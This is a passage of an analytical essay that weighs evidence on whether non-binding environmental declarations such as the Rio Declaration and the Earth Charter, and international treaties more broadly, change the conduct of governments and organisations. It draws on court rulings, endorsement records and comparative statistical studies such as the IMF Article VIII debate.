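The Rio Declaration's precautionary principle probably had little to do with what happened to the tanneries. The court had ordered 57 of them to close in May 1995 and about 162 more that September, well before its 1996 judgment declared precaution part of Indian law. That judgment suspended the closures to give the owners more time. Indian law had long prohibited the pollution, and the authorities had spent ten years trying to persuade the tanneries to stop. Rajamani adds in *The Precautionary Principle* that the case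 involved no scientific uncertainty, since the damage was already plain to see.

The judgment seems to have mattered more for later cases. A statute now requires India's environmental tribunal to apply the precautionary principle, and the Supreme Court relied on the principle to ban the pesticide endosulfan while a committee studied the harm it might do. Principle 15 was written for such cases, but Rajamani finds few others. Indian judges usually cite precaution when the harm is well understood, often to say that it is better to be safe than sorry.

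The clearest case of a Rio principle becoming binding comes from deep-sea mining. Companies that want to explore for minerals on the seabed beyond national waters need a state to sponsor them. The exploration regulations require sponsoring states to apply a precautionary approach "as reflected in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration". The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) that the regulations had turned a non-binding statement into a binding obligation. One set of regulations also includes the precautionary approach in the standard exploration contract, which makes it binding on the companies as well.

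The judges also held that precaution is part of the ordinary care that a sponsoring state must take, even where the regulations do not apply. They saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required.

Principle 17 calls for an impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects on the environment, before a national authority decides on any project likely to do significant harm. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina argued that Uruguay had approved a large mill on their shared river without a proper assessment. The court held that international law may now require an assessment wherever an industrial project risks significant harm across a border. It let each state decide what the assessment should contain.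 It also found no duty to consult local people in the documents Argentina cited, although Uruguay had consulted them.

Uruguay had already accepted that it had to carry out an assessment, so the new rule had little effect on the outcome of the dispute. The court found that Uruguay had broken procedural duties under a 1975 treaty on the river, but it refused Argentina's request to have the mill dismantled. Payne (2010) notes in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* that the mill had been making pulp since November 2007.

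In July 2025 the same court gave the United Nations General Assembly an advisory opinion on climate change. It held that precaution guides states in working out how much care they must take to prevent significant environmental harm, but is not a separate obligation under the climate treaties. It treated impact assessment as one form of a more general duty to assess environmental risks. It also accepted that non-binding norms can help set the standards for judging a state's care. The opinion is not binding, and it is too recent for there to be much evidence of its effect on what governments do.

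### Agenda 21 and local government

One chapter of the action programme, Agenda 21, called for most local authorities in each country to consult their residents and agree on a "local Agenda 21" by 1996. ICLEI, an international association of local governments, counted about 1,800 participating authorities in 64 countries in a first survey in the mid-1990s, and 6,416 in 113 countries for the UN's 2002 summit in Johannesburg. More than 5,000 of the authorities in the later count were in Europe.

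These are large numbers for a voluntary programme, but they include any authority that had made a formal commitment or begun the process. A council that had only passed a resolution could count the same as one that had rewritten its transport plan. ICLEI also promoted the programme, so it had a reason to count generously. The concentration in Europe suggests that money, staff and national campaigns mattered at least as much as the text, which was the same everywhere.

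In an essay in an Earth Charter book, Klaus Bosselmann and Prue Taylor argue that Agenda 21 has affected practice more than any other treaty or document on sustainable development. They call its adoption by councils, businesses and schools a "bottom-up ratification", but give no figures to support their claim about its effect. Both advised on the drafting of the Earth Charter, and they present Agenda 21 as a precedent the charter could follow.

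### How much did Rio add?

Impact assessment is the hardest change to attribute to Rio, because governments were already requiring it. The US Congress made it compulsory for major federal projects in 1969. By 1992 the European Community had a directive on it, the UN Environment Programme had published guidelines, and governments had negotiated the Espoo Convention on assessing harm across borders. When the court discussed impact assessment in the pulp mills case, it relied on the practice of states and did not mention Rio's Principle 17.

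| Principle | What existed before Rio | Where later law took it up | Rio's likely contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: information, participation, justice | OECD work; a European directive on information (1990) | Aarhus and Escazú, which both cite it | Some of the impetus in Europe, probably more in Latin America |
| 15: precaution | World Charter for Nature (1982) | Seabed regulations; Vellore, with changes | The standard wording |
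| 17: impact assessment | US statute (1969); European directive (1985); UN guidelines (1987); Espoo (1991) | National laws, many with other models to copy | Worldwide acceptance, and perhaps faster adoption |

Rio may still have helped impact assessment spread to countries that did not yet require it, but those countries had other reasons to adopt it, including pressure from lenders. In the pulp mills case, the World Bank's private-sector arm commissioned its own study of the mill's combined effects and paid for more than 80 interviews with people on both sides of the river. If a government expects a lender to demand an assessment anyway, it loses little by making it a legal requirement.

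Political scientists study such problems through process tracing. They use documents and interviews to reconstruct the steps between a suspected cause and its effect, and check each step against rival explanations. One kind of check, called a hoop test, looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If Rio caused a law, for instance, the law must have come after Rio, and its drafters must have known about the declaration. The American statute fails this test. Nearly every environmental law enacted since 1992 passes it, so passing is weak evidence that Rio caused a law.

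A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be surprising unless the explanation were true. Its strength depends on how much likelier it is if Rio mattered than if it did not:

$$\frac{P(\text{Rio mattered} \mid E)}{P(\text{Rio did not} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{Rio mattered})}{P(E \mid \text{Rio did not})} \times \frac{P(\text{Rio mattered})}{P(\text{Rio did not})}$$

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that the Rio Declaration influenced a country's policy, then learns that the country passed an impact assessment law in 1995. If the chance of such a law was 90 per cent with Rio's influence and 80 per cent without it, the probability that Rio had an influence rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. Now suppose the researcher finds minutes in which officials drop their own draft because it conflicts with Principle 17. If the chance of finding such minutes was 30 per cent with Rio's influence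 and 1 per cent without it, the probability rises to 97 per cent.

The seabed regulations come close to this standard because they name Principle 15, but that shows only where the wording came from. Without Rio, the drafters could have taken the idea of precaution from another source. The UN climate convention, which governments adopted in May 1992, a few weeks before the Rio conference, contains almost the same sentence about scientific certainty. Later lawmakers who used that sentence without naming a source could have taken it from either text. The court rulings also supply very little evidence of what officials or companies would have done without the declaration.

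### The state of the planet

Sceptics can point to greenhouse gas emissions, which the Rio Declaration did not bring under control. The court's climate opinion for the United Nations cites an estimate that 42 per cent of the greenhouse gases people emitted from the start of industrialisation to 2019 were emitted after 1989. If industrialisation is taken to start in 1850, as is usual in these estimates, average annual emissions were more than three times as high from 1990 to 2019 as from 1850 to 1989.

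Defenders of the declaration usually reply that outcomes are the wrong test, because the declaration does not limit emissions, and emissions depend on population, economic growth and the price of coal. This is a fair answer to someone who calls the declaration worthless because emissions rose, since much larger forces can conceal its effect. But by the same reasoning, no improvement can be used as evidence that the declaration worked. Nor does the reply justify dismissing all evidence against the declaration. A researcher could compare officials' decisions before and after they had to read impact assessments to find out whether they refused more harmful projects.

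Some of the Rio Declaration's influence may also have worked against environmental protection. Principle 3 affirms a right to development, and Handl observes that people frequently invoke it as a counterweight to such protection. A government could, for example, cite it to defend a new coal mine.

### What modest wording gained and lost

At Rio, European governments tried and failed to have precaution called a "principle". The declaration uses "approach" instead, a word that committed states to less. The stronger term still appeared later in the French version of the seabed contract, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice wrote of the "precautionary approach or principle", apparently treating the difference as minor.

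Bolder wording might have met opposition, as an earlier text did. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, said that risky activities should not go ahead if their potential harm is not fully understood. The United States voted against it. Rajamani describes Rio's milder definition as the most cited and the least controversial. The comparison is imperfect because Rio also had far more publicity, but agreed wording has a clear advantage. A negotiator can offer a reluctant government a sentence it has already accepted, and a judge can quote the same sentence when ruling against a state. Smaller groups of willing countries can agree on stricter rules later, as they did at Aarhus.

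A declaration's wording can also be too weak to be useful. Principle 16 states only that national authorities should "endeavour to promote" the idea that polluters should pay, and it adds qualifications about trade and the public interest. In 2025 the court called this a recommendation and declined to treat it as part of the law that applied to climate change. Its main reasons were that the climate treaties do not include the principle and that states have not accepted it as a general rule between themselves. Firmer wording in 1992 might have changed that, if governments had agreed to it.

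Governments probably would not have agreed to a stronger text, since developing countries had already rejected a detailed, treaty-style charter. Still, the compromise gave up quite a lot. Principle 1 describes people as "entitled to a healthy and productive life in harmony with nature" but stops short of a right to a healthy environment, which the General Assembly recognised only in 2022, in another non-binding text. Under Principle 13, states were to develop the law on liability for environmental damage, but according to Handl they mostly preferred to make private firms liable rather than themselves.

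The Rio Declaration is addressed to states and placed fewer demands on companies. Chee heads a chapter on transnational companies "from regulation to 'partnership in sustainable development'". A company could ignore the declaration for years without breaking a promise, because it had not made one, whereas the AI pledges name the companies that made them. The declaration affected companies mostly through later law. For example, a mining firm with a contract to explore for seabed sulphides must take the precautionary approach set out in Principle 15.

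## What endorsing the Earth Charter led to

The Earth Charter's promoters asked companies, schools and town councils directly to sign it, whereas the Rio Declaration reached them mostly through governments. More than 2,000 organisations signed the Charter in the first five years, according to the history page on the Earth Charter website. There is much less evidence that they behaved differently afterwards.

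### Who endorsed, and what they promised

The 2,000 endorsers included UNESCO and IUCN, a conservation union whose members include governments and campaign groups. The movement says they represented millions of people. A trade union with a million members can add a million people to that total even if only its executive committee has read the charter.

The total also mixes endorsers with very different powers. Earth Charter International, which runs the movement, has described endorsers as ranging from individuals to cities, governments and global institutions. A city that can change its building rules and a discussion group with little power to act each add one to the count. The headline total isn't broken down into cities, schools, faith groups, companies and governments, so it doesn't show how many endorsers had the power to change much.

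Endorsing the Earth Charter has never required a specific action. People who sign the pledge on Earth Charter International's *Commit to the Earth Charter* promise to "strive to turn this vision into reality" and to apply the charter's principles in their daily lives and work. Organisations that sign also allow the movement to publicise their commitment. At one time, endorsers could also become "Engaged Endorsers", which meant promoting the charter, contributing to the movement and following the principles to the best of their ability.

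Nobody seems to have checked whether endorsers did any of this. Lavrik, Jimenez and Vilela (2018), in *The Global Pact for the Environment As a Next Step*, write that people and organisations apply the charter in many different ways "without a centralized compliance system". All three worked with the charter's secretariat, so they would probably have known if such a system existed.

Even an inspector would have struggled to prove a breach. Suppose a furniture company endorses the charter and then buys timber from a cleared rainforest. Critics could say that it has shown no respect for the community of life, and the company could answer that it is still striving and has already improved its packaging. Outsiders could know exactly what the company bought and still be unable to prove that it broke its word, which weakens the reputation mechanism.

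Signalling is no better an explanation, because a careless company can sign the Charter as easily as a careful one. If endorsement changed conduct, it probably did so by persuading people, or by giving employees and residents a text to quote back at whoever had signed it.

### The search for official recognition

The movement wanted governments to recognise the charter too. Its commissioners and staff spent a year trying to get the UN's 2002 summit on sustainable development in Johannesburg to mention it. Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, praised the charter in his speech to the opening session. In the closing days, the first draft of the summit's political declaration referred to "the challenges posed in the Earth Charter". Negotiators meeting behind closed doors deleted the reference on the last day.

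The final declaration still contains some of the charter's language. In it, governments accept a responsibility to one another and to "the greater community of life", in nearly the same words as the charter's preamble. This is strong evidence that the wording came from the charter, because diplomats are unlikely to have come up with such a phrase independently.

Losing the name still mattered, because nothing in the Johannesburg text would lead a judge or an official to the Earth Charter. Seabed regulations that cite Principle 15, by contrast, direct their readers to the Rio Declaration. Some governments may have wanted the Earth Charter to go unmentioned, since they had never negotiated its 77 principles.

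UNESCO was more welcoming. In October 2003 its general conference, in which member governments vote, recognised the charter as an important ethical framework for sustainable development. The member states also said they intended to use it in education. In November 2004 IUCN passed a resolution that made the charter a guide to its own policy. The resolution also encouraged member states to determine what role the charter could play in their own policies, which a state could do and still decide to give it no role.

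The UN General Assembly has never adopted or endorsed the Earth Charter, though it endorsed the Rio Declaration the same year governments adopted it.

### Is the charter soft law?

The Earth Charter is soft law in the broad sense of any non-binding norm. Many international lawyers use the term more narrowly, for texts backed by states or by organisations that states have set up. Klaus Bosselmann, who advised the charter's drafters on law, and Prue Taylor argued in the mid-2000s that it was becoming soft law in this narrower sense too. They conceded that it had not yet been recognised as such, but thought it had all the necessary elements.

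Their case rests partly on the charter's content. Treaties and other binding documents already refer to most of its principles, and in their view no other single document explains as well how those principles fit together. They also stress the worldwide consultation behind the text, which they consider a broader basis of agreement than the negotiations that produced Agenda 21.

Bosselmann and Taylor saw several ways for the charter to gain legal force. It might become customary law as endorsements spread. The UN might turn it into a draft for states to negotiate, or governments might borrow from it for their own laws. They thought the most promising course was to call the charter a new kind of "global law", based on agreement among the world's people. They argued that states were losing the authority to lead because they had failed for so long to deliver sustainable development.

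The first of these routes, customary law, is the least plausible. It grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it, so endorsements by schools don't contribute to it, however many there are. A UN negotiation would hand the text to governments, which failed to agree on an Earth Charter in 1992. Borrowing is more realistic, but governments can find most of the principles they might borrow in other sources.

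The idea of global law depends on the claim that the charter expresses a consensus. Organisations that disliked the text had no vote on it and could stay away, so even a long list of endorsers does not show how much disagreement there was. Bosselmann and Taylor accept that the charter does not represent the whole of global civil society, giving corporate interests as an example of what is missing. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a case of states accepting an idea that citizens had championed first. But the UN General Assembly adopted that declaration in 1948, and it has not adopted the Earth Charter.

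Whether the Earth Charter counts as soft law depends on the definition. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Soft law* acknowledges that the term conventionally requires explicit support from governments or intergovernmental organisations, but deliberately widens it to cover civil society texts, on the grounds that states are laggards. That may be true of states, but the term needs widening only because such texts don't meet the conventional definition. The monitor is a database of legal initiatives to protect nature, and its entry for the charter, *The Earth Charter*, classifies it as a civil society declaration.

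In the charter's closing section, its drafters called on nations to put its principles into effect through a binding international agreement. The nearest attempt was the Global Pact for the Environment, a draft treaty that a group of jurists, politicians and other experts wrote in 2017 and the French government took to the UN. Lavrik and colleagues report that Nicholas Robinson, Antonio Herman Benjamin and Parvez Hassan helped draft both texts. They also note that one article of the pact would have required cooperation to conserve, protect and restore the integrity of the Earth's ecosystems and "community of life".

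Most of that sentence comes from Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, in which governments had already promised to "conserve, protect and restore" the integrity of the Earth's ecosystem. The sentence's last three words come from the Earth Charter. That wording and the shared drafters make it likely that the Earth Charter had some influence on the draft, though the French constitution's environmental charter was another model.

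In May 2018, 143 states in the General Assembly voted to set up a working group on the proposed pact. A year later the group recommended a political declaration instead of a treaty. If states had adopted the pact, the charter would have contributed at least a little to a binding text.

### What users report

According to the movement's history page, people have based peace negotiations on the charter, consulted it when writing laws and codes of ethics, and taught from it. The page also describes the charter as an important influence on UNESCO's plan for a decade of education for sustainable development. It is harder to tell whether the charter changed the outcomes, because negotiators who used it might have reached the same agreement with a different text or with none.

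The Itaipu dam, on the border between Brazil and Paraguay, is a more concrete case. In 2003 the company that runs it began a programme with nearby Brazilian municipalities to protect the streams that feed its reservoir, using the Earth Charter as one of the guiding texts. The programme won a United Nations water prize in 2015, but accounts of its success come largely from the company and its partners. The company may also have done the same work without the charter, since a dam operator has good commercial reasons to keep soil and pollution out of its reservoir. We lack a comparison with a similar dam whose owner spent as much on the surrounding land without using the charter.

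Teaching programmes are common, and the immediate change, adding the charter to a course, is easy to confirm. Reports on these programmes usually come from the teachers and organisations that chose to use the charter. To find out whether the charter affected conduct, a researcher would need to compare the pupils with others who had an equally keen teacher and an ordinary course on the environment. Measuring what the pupils throw away would also be better than asking whether they agree with the charter, because children quickly learn which answers their teachers want.

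The movement produced EC-Assess, a self-assessment tool for organisations, in which users rate both their commitment to each principle and their performance. The gap between the two ratings could start a useful conversation, but the ratings are weak evidence of change because organisations rate themselves. If an organisation's performance rating rises from 4 to 6, it may have improved, or a more generous person may have filled in the form. The rating could even fall while conduct improves, if staff learn about problems they had overlooked.

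The movement has also reviewed its own record. Earth Charter International's *Earth Charter +5 Progress Report* has one chapter on its finances from 2000 to 2005 and another on dissemination and endorsement. Readers can use these chapters to estimate what it cost to obtain an endorsement. Estimating the cost of a change in conduct would also require knowing how many endorsers would have done the same things anyway, which a movement cannot learn from its own accounts.

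There seems to be no independent evaluation of whether endorsing the Earth Charter changed conduct, either through a controlled study or by comparing endorsers' conduct before and after they signed. The effect of endorsement is therefore unknown, which does not mean there was none.

A simple before-and-after study could easily mislead. Worldconnectors' *Earth Charter Endorsement* records that Earth Charter International launched a new endorsement campaign on 10 November 2020, appealing to people whose habits the COVID-19 pandemic had interrupted. An office that signed that month might have used much less electricity in 2020 than in 2019, and more again in 2022, because its staff went home and then came back.

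An experiment would be cheap. The movement could list 400 town councils, invite a random half of them to endorse the charter, and later compare energy use in all 400. Suppose 30 per cent of the invited councils endorsed it and 5 per cent of the others did so unprompted, and that energy use fell by one percentage point more, on average, in the invited group. If the invitation itself had no other effect, the estimated effect on councils that endorsed because of it would be

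$$\frac{1}{0.30 - 0.05} = 4 \text{ percentage points}$$

This design deals with the selection effect because councils are invited at random, regardless of their enthusiasm. A small effect might still be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation among 400 councils.

Without such studies, supporters can read bad news as a reason to keep endorsing the charter. HOPE Australia's *HOPE Special Edition Newsletter on the Earth Charter* (2026) cites UN figures showing that only 35 per cent of the targets under the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted in 2015, are on track or making moderate progress, while 18 per cent have gone backwards. The newsletter treats this as more than a technical or financial failure. That may be so, but people have been endorsing the charter for a quarter of a century, and if supporters take poor results as evidence that the world needs the charter's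 ethics, it is hard to see what results would show that endorsing it doesn't help.

### The charter and Rio compared

The two declarations differ in almost everything that might explain their influence.

| | Earth Charter | Rio Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to it | Anyone who wished to | Governments |
| Scope | Environment, poverty, democracy, peace | Environment and development |
| Cost of accepting it | Almost nothing | Long negotiations, and some loss of room to object later |
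| Clearest traces | Endorsements, courses, some borrowed phrases | Treaties, regulations, court rulings |
| Evidence of changed conduct | Mostly users' own reports | Little, and mostly indirect |

Precaution allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and Principle 6(a) of the Earth Charter state it in much the same form. Governments cited Rio when they adopted their first regulations on seabed exploration in July 2000, but they could hardly have cited the charter, which had been launched only two weeks earlier. They cited Rio again in the 2010 regulations for seabed sulphides. By then the charter had been available for a decade and had UNESCO's recognition.

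Habit may explain part of this, since drafters like to repeat wording that has already passed. Governments had also accepted Rio's wording, whereas an official who quotes the Earth Charter has to persuade colleagues that a text from outside government deserves their attention.

The charter's breadth probably made this harder. A finance ministry might accept its passages on precaution but object to those on military spending or the distribution of wealth, and citing the charter by name invokes all of them. The same breadth is an advantage in a classroom, where nobody has to vote on the text. The Dumfries House Principles on AI are also broad, but have no signatories.

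Legal citations may also overstate Rio's influence relative to the Earth Charter's, because researchers can search archives of regulations and judgments but have no record of how the charter affected, say, a pupil who read it in 2003 and now runs a water company. If the charter worked mainly by persuading such people, researchers could easily miss its influence, and its promoters could just as easily imagine influence it didn't have.

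## Comparative studies of governments that signed

Nobody has compared the Earth Charter's endorsers with similar organisations that did not endorse it, but researchers have often made such comparisons for governments. Most of this work concerns treaties, which have official records of who joined and when, so it is only indirect evidence about declarations. Still, if a treaty changes nothing, a declaration with the same content and no more supervision is unlikely to do better.

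### The North Sea declarations

In *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998) examine both binding and non-binding agreements and judge them by their effectiveness. By that standard, a non-binding agreement can outperform a binding one.

The North Sea allows an unusually direct comparison because many of the same governments used both binding and non-binding agreements against the same pollution. From the 1970s, two conventions dealt with dumping at sea and pollution from land, but progress was slow. Ministers from the surrounding countries then began to hold separate conferences, in Bremen in 1984, London in 1987 and The Hague in 1990. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Ministerial Declarations* (1995) reprints the non-binding texts they agreed. In London they promised to roughly halve the dangerous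 substances entering the sea between 1985 and 1995, along with the phosphorus and nitrogen entering vulnerable areas.

Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared the North Sea conferences with agreements on air pollution and fishing subsidies. They concluded that soft law made ambitious goals easier mostly because it was flexible about who took part and which industries to cover, and less because it was not legally binding. Spain and Portugal, for example, belonged to the convention on pollution from land but have no North Sea coast, so the conferences could leave them out. Ministers could also discuss farms, sewage works and ships at one meeting. If this explanation is right, a binding agreement among the same few governments might have been almost as ambitious.

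The conferences also reviewed progress, so a government that made a promise in London had to account for it in The Hague. Skjærseth and colleagues found that ambitious soft law put pressure on laggards in talks over binding rules, provided that the issue was politically prominent and governments broadly agreed about the risks and the options. Britain had long defended dumping sewage sludge at sea, but shortly before the 1990 conference it announced that it would stop by 1998. The timing suggests that the conference influenced the decision, although campaigners and the European Community were also pressing Britain.

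Review worked better for phosphorus than for nitrogen. Most of the countries met the phosphorus target but missed the nitrogen target, though the same ministers had promised both and attended the same review meetings. A government can remove a lot of phosphorus by treating sewage and changing detergents, but much of the nitrogen runs off farmland, so cutting it means changing what thousands of farmers do.

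Binding law also caught up, as the European Community passed directives on sewage and on nitrates from farming in 1991 and a single new convention, OSPAR, replaced the two old ones after 1992. In 1995 the *Ministerial Declaration of the Fourth International Conference* on the Protection of the North Sea described the new legal frameworks as creating "effectively a new situation". *North Sea Pollution Control* (2012) concludes that the conferences, the convention and the European Union did different jobs, all of them necessary. The declarations seem to have helped more with setting goals quickly than with carrying them out. Skjærseth and colleagues likewise found that binding agreements were usually implemented better, partly because governments prepared them more thoroughly and partly because of intrusive checks. They add that governments can build such checks into soft law too.

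When soft and binding rules overlap, the soft one can easily get the credit for the other's work. Researchers often use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among outsiders from the change among members. Suppose that members' emissions fall from 100 to 80 while outsiders' fall from 100 to 90. The estimated effect is

$$(80 - 100) - (90 - 100) = -10$$

But suppose half of the members also belong to the European Union, and their emissions fell to 70, while the other members' emissions fell only to 90. The members outside the EU did no better than non-members, so EU law probably caused the 10-point difference. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* found something like this for the Sofia Protocol, a UN agreement on air pollution. The protocol is a treaty, but the study calls it "soft" and attributes its apparent effect to an EU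 directive, probably because the EU could enforce the directive.

Studies of other non-binding texts have mixed findings. The World Health Organization's 2010 code on recruiting health workers discourages rich countries from hiring staff whom poorer countries badly need. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* questioned informed people in four high-income countries eleven months and four years after the code's adoption. Both times, most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result. Soltvedt's *Soft Law, Solid Implementation?* is more positive about how Norway carried out six Arctic Council recommendations, and considers precision, monitoring and the involvement of affected groups as explanations. Norway is a fairly easy test, though, because it has a capable civil service and usually supports such efforts.

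Similar governments may also interpret the same non-binding text differently. *Internationalization of Protected Areas in Norway and Sweden* found that the two countries responded similarly to legal rules on nature reserves. Non-legal norms mainly strengthened traditional conservation in Sweden, but in Norway they strengthened the idea that local communities should use the land sustainably. Each country apparently took from the non-legal norms what suited its existing policy.

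### Human rights treaties

Guatemala had ratified all six of the main UN human rights treaties by 1992, but abuses there reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, tested whether such cases are typical, using data on 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They graded each country's conduct every year from 1 (terror throughout the population) to 5 (repression is rare), based mainly on US State Department reports. They then compared the grades with the number of treaties each country had ratified and the number of international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to, allowing for wealth, trade, population, democracy and the previous year's grade.

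Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that countries that had ratified more human rights treaties had somewhat worse human rights records than otherwise similar countries that had ratified fewer, while countries with more ties to international organisations had better records. They call this a "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify for show, and may even use the treaties to deflect criticism while repression gets worse, but campaigners can use the treaties' principles to put pressure on them.

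The harmful effect of ratification is the weaker of the two findings. Ratification and reported repression both rose during the period, which could make them look connected. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for changes that affected all countries in a given year, the estimated effect of ratification was still negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The link between better conduct and membership in international organisations remained, but repressive governments make it hard for people to join such groups, so membership may be partly a result of better conduct. The study offers good evidence that ratification did not reliably improve conduct, but much weaker evidence that it made conduct worse.

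An average over all countries can hide an effect in some of them. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons found the clearest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor entrenched dictatorships. People in a stable democracy already have courts and elections, so a human rights treaty adds little. Those under a dictatorship have much more to gain but cannot safely organise, while people in the countries between these extremes have both a reason to use the treaty and some chance of winning. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) stress the pessimistic side of this pattern in *Justice Lost!*, arguing that human rights law fails to matter where people need it most.

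### The Helsinki Final Act

The best-known case of campaigners using a text against its signatories is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 governments signed in 1975. The Soviet Union wanted the Act mainly because it accepted Europe's post-war borders, and agreed to the human rights passages in return. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that those passages helped to bring down communist rule. In Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's summary of his argument, governments made an empty commitment that people outside government then took advantage of.

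In May 1976 a group of dissidents in Moscow began to collect reports of violations and send them to the governments that had signed the Final Act. Similar groups appeared in other Soviet republics, and in January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents issued Charter 77, a manifesto that quoted their government's promises. The Final Act also provided for follow-up meetings, held in Belgrade from 1977 and Madrid from 1980, where Western diplomats could raise individual cases. Soviet diplomats could not easily call this interference in their internal affairs.

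For about ten years after they signed the Final Act, the signatories' conduct mostly got worse. The Soviet authorities imprisoned or exiled so many of the Moscow group that the few remaining members disbanded it in 1982. Researchers comparing repression in 1974 and 1984 would have concluded that the Final Act had failed, but if they had extended the comparison to 1990, they would have judged it a great success.

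The long delay also leaves room for other causes, including a failing economy and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to use force to keep communist governments in power in Eastern Europe. It is uncertain whether the non-binding text itself was responsible, because Charter 77 also relied heavily on two binding UN human rights treaties that Czechoslovakia had ratified. Albania's was the only communist government in Europe that refused to sign. It was among the most repressive and the last to fall, but it had cut itself off from the rest of Europe long before 1975, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened in Poland or Czechoslovakia without the Final Act.

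### Do agreements constrain or screen?

Researchers have debated the selection effect most thoroughly over a rule about foreign payments. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its treaty, which commits them not to restrict payments abroad for imports and other current transactions. In data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for the others. Simmons estimated in 2000 that, after allowing for measurable differences such as economic growth, accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

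von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, noticed that much of the change came too early. About four years before signing, the share of future signers with restrictions fell sharply, from 70 to 31 per cent. This makes sense given how the IMF worked. It first encouraged a country to lift its restrictions and only then urged it to sign. Countries that would eventually sign had also behaved differently from those that never did, even long before signing.

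Some of the differences between signers and non-signers are hard to measure, such as how strongly a finance minister believes in open markets. Von Stein's model therefore has an equation for a country's tendency to sign and others for its tendency to restrict payments. In simplified form,

$$\text{sign} = \theta + w\gamma + \mu \qquad\qquad \text{restrict} = \alpha + x\beta + \varepsilon$$

Here w and x are factors the researcher can measure, and μ and ε stand for everything else. If a country signs although its measured characteristics made that unlikely, it probably had some unmeasured reason, which means a high μ. If such countries also restrict payments unusually rarely, the same hidden cause may explain both, and an ordinary comparison would wrongly attribute their restraint to signing. Von Stein estimated a correlation of about −0.53 between μ and ε among signers, which suggests such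 a cause. After allowing for it, the effect of signing fell to about 13 points, and von Stein concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain governments.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that an agreement governments would suffer for breaking should attract those that mean to keep it, and can also restrain them when they are later tempted to break it. They added that a government may lift restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the early change. Von Stein had already considered this and thought it unlikely, because restrictions were rarest in the year of signing and became more common again afterwards.

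Their statistical objections are stronger. When they removed the correction for hidden causes from von Stein's model, the estimate for countries one year past their last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the drop from 27 points therefore came from other choices, such as how to account for the time since a country last restricted payments. They also showed that one variable in the model predicted signing perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable.

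Simmons and Hopkins preferred to match each signer with a similar country that did not sign. Both countries had to have had restrictions equally often over the previous four years. Simmons and Hopkins also looked for similar wealth, trade and signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 signers.

| Estimate | Reduction in restrictions (percentage points) | What it allows for |
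|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 50 | Nothing |
| Simmons's original estimate | Up to 27 | Measured differences |
| von Stein | About 13 | Measured and hidden differences, under strong assumptions |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries | 24 in the year after signing | Measured differences, including signs of political will |

The last figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the true effect could be very small or larger than anyone had suggested. Matching also cannot rule out hidden causes. The IMF generally refused to let a country sign while it still had restrictions, so a government that decided to open its economy for its own reasons would lift them and sign at about the same time. Its matched partner, which had made no such decision, would not change its policy, and the difference between the two would look like an effect of the treaty.

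Even so, every estimate in the exchange is above zero but well below the simple gap of 50 points. Selection probably explains at least half of the gap, and the promise may explain some of the rest. Most declarations have no body like the IMF to check a government's conduct before it signs, so they may also screen governments less well.

### What 224 evaluations found

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a much broader review that Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022. The reviewers looked for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries and found 224 studies. Treaties on trade and finance generally had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results,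 including more child labour, though desperate governments may have been especially keen to sign it.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only feature of treaty design associated with better results. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. This weakens the case that publicity and review can replace sanctions, although the North Sea case suggests they sometimes can.

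The result on enforcement calls for caution because governments do not impose sanctions at random, and they may accept them mostly where they already expect to comply. To combine very different outcomes, the reviewers also converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A higher score can therefore reflect firmer evidence of a smaller effect. For example, an improvement of 1 point with a standard error of 0.25 scores 4, while an improvement of 10 points with a standard error of 5 scores 2.

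Hoffman also reports that effects were much smaller when researchers counted from ratification rather than signing, and absent when they counted from the date a treaty came into force. Hoffman takes this as evidence that successful treaties work by socialising governments during the talks. The Article VIII debate suggests instead that governments sign when they are already changing course. Either way, governments seem to change little more once a promise becomes law.

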